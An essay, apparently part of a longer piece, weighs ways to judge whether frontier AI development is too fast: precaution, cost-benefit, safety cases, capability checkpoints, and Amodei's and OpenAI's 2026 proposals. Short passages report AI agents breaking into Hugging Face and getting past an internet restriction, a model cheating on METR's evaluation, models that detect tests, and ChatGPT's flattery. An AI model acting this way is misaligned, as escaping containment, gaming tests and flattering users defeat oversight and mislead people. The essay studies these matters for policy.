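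Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain the calls for a slowdown. The July signatories included senior people at Meta and Thinking Machines, which aren't leading the race and would have little to gain from freezing it. A delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself helps its competitors. Even when a company has a selfish reason for saying something, it can still be true. Aircraft makers benefit when strict certification keeps out new rivals, but passengers still need the certification. Suspicion about the leading companies' motives is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't justify having none.

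### Would China slow down too?

China's government rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt efforts to govern AI globally.

This is a reasonable reading of the essay from Beijing's point of view. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and his plan would keep American limits on selling advanced chips to China. If both countries then slowed down by the same amount, the United States would stay ahead. It is hard to persuade a rival to stay behind by telling it that its lead would be a catastrophe. This is an example of high enmity, which lowers everyone's safety in the 2013 model.

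Rival countries can still make agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their nuclear missiles during the Cold War, partly because each could count the other's launch sites from satellites. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating those treaties. One likely reason is that it's hard to see what a data centre is doing. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which may help them warn each other but doesn't slow AI development in either country.

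President Trump refuses to slow AI development because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. He told reporters that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Amodei's own figures partly support this objection to slowing down. American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its entire lead if it stopped alone for a year. It could not be sure of regaining that lead, and the American companies that had stopped would then have less influence over how safely the world builds AI.

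Three replies to this argument are stronger for a short delay than a long one. First, a six-week delay would use up only about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Second, a thief who steals a model's weights could erase the lead overnight, so a company that uses the delay to protect its weights may preserve more of the lead than it gives up. Third, Chinese developers have relied partly on training their models on the answers of American models. To the extent that they still do, a delay by American developers would slow them too.

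Trump's slogan also holds only if the winner can control what it has built. If it can't, winning is worth nothing and both countries lose, as in the two-company game. Trump can consistently reject this argument because he thinks the feared disasters won't happen. John Strand, who runs a security firm, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. Both sides must also believe there is something to fear.

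### Why a worried company stays in the race

Amodei has another reason for not stopping, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that if a careful company succeeds, its rivals will copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies usually become more interested in that practice. He concedes that this method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

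RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this reasoning with numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping while others continue would then seem to lower the chance of a good outcome.

The size of the benefit depends on how likely Anthropic is to win. If it has a one-in-four chance, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 65%. But if its presence makes other companies hurry enough to lower that chance by more than five percentage points, the world would be better off without it in the race. Nobody has measured that effect. Any other company can make the same argument about itself, and if each believes it is the careful one, none of them will stop.

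Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If so, his main obstacle is the race, which inspectors and treaties could eventually remove. Otherwise, he disagrees with supporters of a pause about how dangerous AI is, and a treaty wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

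## How should anyone judge whether the pace is too fast?

No law or scientific standard defines when a technology is moving too fast. People use several tests, which often give different results because they put the burden of proof on different people. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals that rely on one of these tests, the capability checkpoint.

| Test | What it asks | Who has to prove something |
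|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Is there a plausible threat of serious harm? | Whoever wants a restriction, though certainty isn't necessary |
| Strong precaution | Has anyone shown that the activity is safe? | The developer |
| Costs and benefits | Would going ahead do more good than harm on average? | In theory nobody, in practice whoever wants to change the rules |
| Safety case | Is this system safe enough for this use? | The developer |
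| Capability checkpoint | Has the system reached a set level of ability, and do its safeguards match? | The developer, but only above that level |
| Differential technological development | Will the protective technology arrive before the dangerous one? | Nobody, because it guides spending and doesn't grant or refuse permission |

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify delaying cost-effective measures. Under this weak form of the principle, officials can't use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but they still have to show that the threat is plausible and the measure is worth its cost. This version clearly supports replacing vulnerable encryption before anyone has built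 a quantum computer that can break it.

*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) explains why AI needs something similar. Until about a decade ago, anyone could name simple things that people could do and computers couldn't, such as recognising an object in a picture. AI systems have since matched people on many such tests, often much sooner than expected, so nobody can now give a stable list of what AI can't do. Officials who wait until a risk is well understood may therefore act too late, and the weak form doesn't specify how much they should do in the meantime.

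The strong form of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, scientists and campaigners said that the proponent of an activity should have to make the case for its safety. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This goes further than the Wingspread Statement because a permanent ban gives developers no way to meet the burden, whatever evidence turns up later.

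The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form, applied consistently, forbids every option. Nobody can prove that building a powerful AI system is safe, or that banning it is, since a ban might prevent a cure for a disease. Supporters can avoid this problem by applying the strong form only to the worst harms, such as human extinction. That seems reasonable, but they then have to say how likely such a harm must be before the rule applies, because almost any technology could conceivably end in disaster.

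Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to drastic restrictions, which is sensible for the future they consider most likely. But precaution is mostly about unlikely cases, and they describe that future as a median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on the alternatives.

### Weighing costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis treats a death from delay and a death from an accident alike, which neither form of precaution does. It works best when it compares releasing a system now with testing it first, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new model would bring society benefits worth 100 but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would instead cause a loss of 600. Releasing it at once is worth, on average,

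0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30

The benefits exceed the costs, so a simple comparison favours release. But suppose a two-month test uses up 10 of the benefits and always finds the fault. The developer then releases the model only if it is sound, which is worth

0.9 × 90 = 81

In this example, even a poor test is worth running first, as long as it has more than a 15% chance of finding the fault. Below that, the losses from delay are greater than the losses the test would prevent.

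The method fails when nobody knows the odds or the size of the loss. A company can estimate both from experience for a routine software fault, but thoughtful people's estimates for losing control of AI differ by a factor of 100 or more, so the answer depends mainly on whose estimate is used. An average also hides who gains and who loses. A model can pass the test because shareholders and customers gain a great deal, even if most of the risk falls on people who never use it.

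### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms produce safety cases after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator starts with a claim, such as "a gas leak will not spread to the living quarters", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with calculations or tests. A regulator then looks for gaps in the argument.

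In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out how a developer could do this for AI. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, but this gets weaker as models improve. If a model does have the ability, the developer can argue that controls such as monitoring and isolation will stop it, though the 2026 break-ins weakened that argument. The developer can also argue that the model won't cause the harm even when it could. That is harder to show when models can detect tests, because their good behaviour may not last outside them.

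Safety cases have a great advantage over a list of test scores because the developer has to say why the scores matter. A well-known weakness is that an engineer who sets out to show that something is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that probably destroyed it.

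Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, therefore recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. For AI, this requires someone with the skill, access and independence to challenge the argument that the system is safe. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, and thinks any company could game them if it chose to. He points out that Anthropic already has a safety document written for California's AI law and a separate policy of its own.

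### Capability checkpoints

A capability checkpoint is a level of ability at which a developer must demonstrate specified safeguards before going further. For example, a rule might bar the sale of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until outsiders have tried for a month to get around its filters and failed. The developer can go as fast as it likes below the checkpoint. Sceptics who expect AI never to reach the dangerous level should have little reason to object to such a rule, because if they are right it will never apply.

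Companies' existing safety frameworks contain rough rules, often called if-then commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends adopting them in this rough form. Building a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so he wants companies to treat commitments as they treat products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and improving it. He suggests that critics worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions those commitments leave open.

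That is good advice for companies that revise in good faith. But a company can also revise a commitment because keeping it is about to become burdensome, as Anthropic's decision to weaken its promise to pause suggests. Critics need to check whether each revision makes the company's commitments stricter or looser.

A checkpoint also depends on measuring ability correctly. Suppose a law had set a checkpoint at a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below or well above it, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating, and lawyers could have argued for months over whether the model had reached it. Even with accurate measurement, a checkpoint covers only the dangers that its drafters anticipated.

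### How safe is safe enough?

Safety cases and checkpoints both require someone to decide what counts as safe enough, and safety engineers object that AI has no agreed threshold. Heidy Khlaaf, who has worked on safety-critical systems, and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that AI developers were replacing established risk thresholds with weaker ones of their own.

Aviation regulators' guidance is that a failure that would probably destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator's goal is that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Numerical targets like these don't guarantee safety, but they let anyone see when the record falls short. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.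 That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate the US goal allows.

Amodei also wanted AI models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do, in a June 2026 essay described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework is much less exact about what counts as a pass, allowing the agency to block a model whose risk was "unacceptable".

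A number would be hard to supply, partly for statistical reasons. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Similarly, to show that a disastrous answer would occur less than once a year among all its users, a developer would need to test the system on as many queries as those users send in three years, without one such answer.

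Aircraft engineers also can't test a whole system long enough to confirm a very low failure rate, so they combine parts that they can test for long enough. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the expected rate is one crash per billion hours. AI developers can't yet do this convincingly. Three copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same faults, and different companies' models have learned from much of the same text, so they may share faults too.

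AI also has other features that make a rate misleading:

- Wear and chance cause many mechanical failures, while an attacker searches for the one request that works. A filter that fails once in a million random attempts may fail every time against someone who has found the trick.
- A flight hour is much like another flight hour. A conversation with a chatbot could be about a recipe or a nerve agent.
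- An airliner model flies for decades, so evidence accumulates. Developers often replace a frontier model within months, and nobody knows how much of the old evidence applies to its successor.

Society can still set a limit on acceptable risk. People could decide that AI shouldn't add more than one in 100,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophe, even though nobody can yet show whether a given model meets that standard. The developer would then have to stop under strong precaution, but could continue under weak precaution while testers improved their methods. Engineers can't settle which approach to take, because the choice is about who should bear the risk while the answer is unknown.

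### The order of inventions

Differential technological development, an idea Bostrom introduced in 2002, concerns the order in which technologies should arrive, whereas every test so far concerns whether a single technology should go ahead. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues grouped the helpful technologies by whether they make a risky technology safer, defend against it, or replace it with something less risky.

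Quantum technology is the best example, because organisations can replace their encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break it, and they can do so without proof that quantum computers are safe.

Protective research is harder to identify in AI. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. A model that finds flaws in cryptography can help either designers or thieves. The idea also gives no stopping point. If safety research doubles in speed while capability research triples, the order of inventions gets worse even though more safety work is being done.

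A government that can't agree on how fast to deploy AI can still make useful decisions about money and computing power. It could fund better ways to inspect models, for example, and few people on either side would object.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's rules combine checkpoints, safety assessments and some control over the order of research. He published them in two essays, which press reports have often mixed up. For example, during the RSA rumour at the end of November, an NDTV Profit article summarised the September essay and said Amodei wasn't proposing a universal 90-day wait.

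| | September essay | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| What it proposes | Three steps for companies and governments | Five principles for a law covering only frontier developers |
| Outside evaluators | Companies should let them in | The law should require it |
| AI that improves AI | Limits are possible, but companies may evade them more easily than tests of behaviour | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
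| Checkpoints | One possible system | Regulators could block training or use |
| Anthropic's own step | A promise to host evaluators | A delayed training run and a 14-day wait |

Amodei wrote in his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. He also wanted better-run training and test environments, more research into what happens inside models, and broader testing.

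In November, Amodei called his proposals "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details of the five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model when it starts to train it and when it starts to use it internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
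- **Tests and audits.** A government agency or licensed outsiders would test for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outsiders access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones.
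- **Pacing.** Regulators could stop the training or use of models that pass set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The "90-day wait" is the upper end of a range, and it restricts only the use of a model to help design its successor. The company could still sell the model and use it for safety work during the wait, and an agency could extend the period. The aim is to give human researchers time to study the model first. The fifth principle is a capability checkpoint, but Diario TI notes that the essay leaves a qualified agency to set the values.

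Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that during this time the company may use a new model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short this wait is. As an optimistic case, he supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, and waiting 90 days would add almost 18 months. These totals are upper limits because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

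Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and which as capability work. Differential development has the same weakness, but it matters more here because the company gains by counting more research as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could check some of those decisions if they see the research plans.

A more basic disagreement is about how much time is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race. Lifland could accept every checkpoint in Amodei's essay and still disagree with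 him about whether passing them takes a year or a decade.

### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It sets out two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

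The second principle is close to Amodei's fifth. The first is more unusual, because it would apply even to an AI system that behaved perfectly. Altman and Brockman argue that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, whatever its intentions. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". A safety case couldn't answer that question, because a system could be safe by every technical measure and still leave people with little say over their future.

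The proposal relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants the law to decide. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI would base that limit mainly on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

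### Perplexity

To tell when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers take the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, and calculate

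log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor scores 0. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance scores about 0.69. Its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the company's figures. The third column converts them, assuming natural logarithms:

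| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical chance given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model that produced major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The rise in score from 37% to 47% looks small compared with the change from a chatbot to a system that solves open problems in mathematics. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear at 70%. He therefore proposes that developers agree not to pass some limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding AI, such as finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

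An advantage of such a limit is that a developer can calculate perplexity during training, before anyone knows what the model can do. Tests for hacking or biology skills come later and cover only the dangers their designers thought of. Pachocki expects that AI could rapidly improve training methods as early as 2027, and thinks safety research is unlikely to keep up.

He also admits four faults:

- Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't see.
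- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after the first stage of training, including step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 covers half the remaining distance. If it is 0.3, the same step covers a fifth.

The third fault, probably the worst for a safety rule, is that perplexity can miss large gains in ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later training, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that improvement. He still considers the measure useful. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI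 Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI and researchers at Google DeepMind also have doubts.

Perplexity also fits OpenAI's first principle badly. A limit "relative to people" needs a human score, but people are poor at predicting the next token. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models did better. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, long before most people worried about keeping control of it. Amodei nevertheless welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step towards a common measure, and they may work better as a warning sign than as a limit.

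### Harm time and repair time

The following test is the author's own construction, not an established method. It compares the time before serious harm is possible, *H*, with the time people need to detect a problem (*D*), understand it (*U*) and repair it (*R*). The pace is too fast if

*D* + *U* + *R* > *H*

The test can apply to both AI and quantum technology, and people can use it without agreeing on how bad the harm would be. However, it needs dates, and many of the dates for AI are missing.

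For encryption, *D* and *U* are close to zero. Shor's result revealed the problem in 1994, and the main replacements have been ready since 2024. Nearly all the remaining time is *R*, the migration:

| What needs protection | When the repair is due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic that already uses hybrid key exchange | Done | Not too fast, as long as the new methods hold |
| Signatures on the US government's priority systems | End of 2031 | Open: it depends on whether a code-breaking machine exists by then |
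| Other systems that follow the 2035 target | 2035 | Too fast for anyone who won't accept a risk of about 28% or more |
| Secrets that an adversary has already recorded | Never | Too fast if the secrets still matter when the machine arrives |

The 28% is the lower of the two averages from Mosca and Piani's survey. Mosca's inequality also adds the number of years the information must stay secret, which the last row covers. In all four rows, organisations have far more control over *R* than over *H*, so judging the pace "too fast" is mainly a reason to migrate sooner.

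For AI, the best-documented dates are those of releases. In 2026 Anthropic released new Claude models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September, at intervals of 45, 39 and 21 days. Tech Trenches dates the next release to 9 November, 48 days later. Outside evaluations vary much more in length:

| Outside evaluation | Time it took | Would it fit between releases? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon for one model | At least one to two weeks | Yes, even in 21 days |
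| METR's investigation inside Anthropic | 11 weeks, or 77 days | No |
| The trial of AI help for laboratory novices | About eight months from first experiment to publication | No |

Only shallow tests keep up with model releases. If METR had started its 77-day investigation on 9 June, it would have finished on 25 August, a month after the next model came out. A biology trial that started the same day would have produced results in February 2027, when Anthropic would have released about six newer models at its 2026 rate.

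These release dates show that evidence goes out of date quickly, but they don't give *H*, because the gap between two releases isn't the time before a harm. Evaluators can also start before a release if the company gives them access. The Claude models belong to different lines, so a new one doesn't always replace the last, and some of what testers learn about one model applies to the next. Frequent releases could be safer than rare ones if each adds little and people can watch what changes. Judging the pace from these dates would require knowing how much more dangerous each model was than the one before, which nobody has measured.

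By this test, the pace isn't too fast for AI faults as visible as ChatGPT's excessive flattery after an update, which OpenAI found and reversed within days, though it may be too fast for faults that take months to notice.

By contrast, developers were clearly running hacking tests on agents faster than they could learn to contain them, because fixing a containment failure took much longer than the attack it allowed. In July, OpenAI's agents needed at most three days to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to conclude that its agents were probably responsible, and the detailed reports came out after 46 days. After 71 days, another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access. That failure was different and less harmful, but it suggests that the repair still wasn't complete. This conclusion about pace applies only to containment.

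The test also applies to the length of a waiting period. Fourteen days is just long enough for METR's quickest evaluation, if nothing goes wrong. Ninety days would cover the 77-day investigation with 13 days to spare, but 60 days wouldn't be enough. If the full 90 days had applied to the models of 9 June, Anthropic couldn't have used them to improve future models until 7 September, by which time it had already released two more. Such a rule might have slowed those later releases, or had little effect because their training was already well advanced, but only Anthropic knows how much each model contributed to the next.

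For the harms that people fear most, such as an engineered disease or a permanent loss of control, the test can't show whether the pace is too fast. *H* could be zero if some model already has the ability and nobody has used it, or it could be decades. *R* may not exist, because some of these harms can't be undone. People who favour strong precaution will see the missing numbers as a reason to stop, while those who favour weak precaution will see a reason to find out quickly.

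Developers could supply some of those numbers. For every serious incident or near miss, they could publish the dates when the model first had the ability involved, when it misbehaved, when someone noticed, when someone understood why, and when the fix passed an outside check. The reports on Hugging Face already give several of those dates for one incident.
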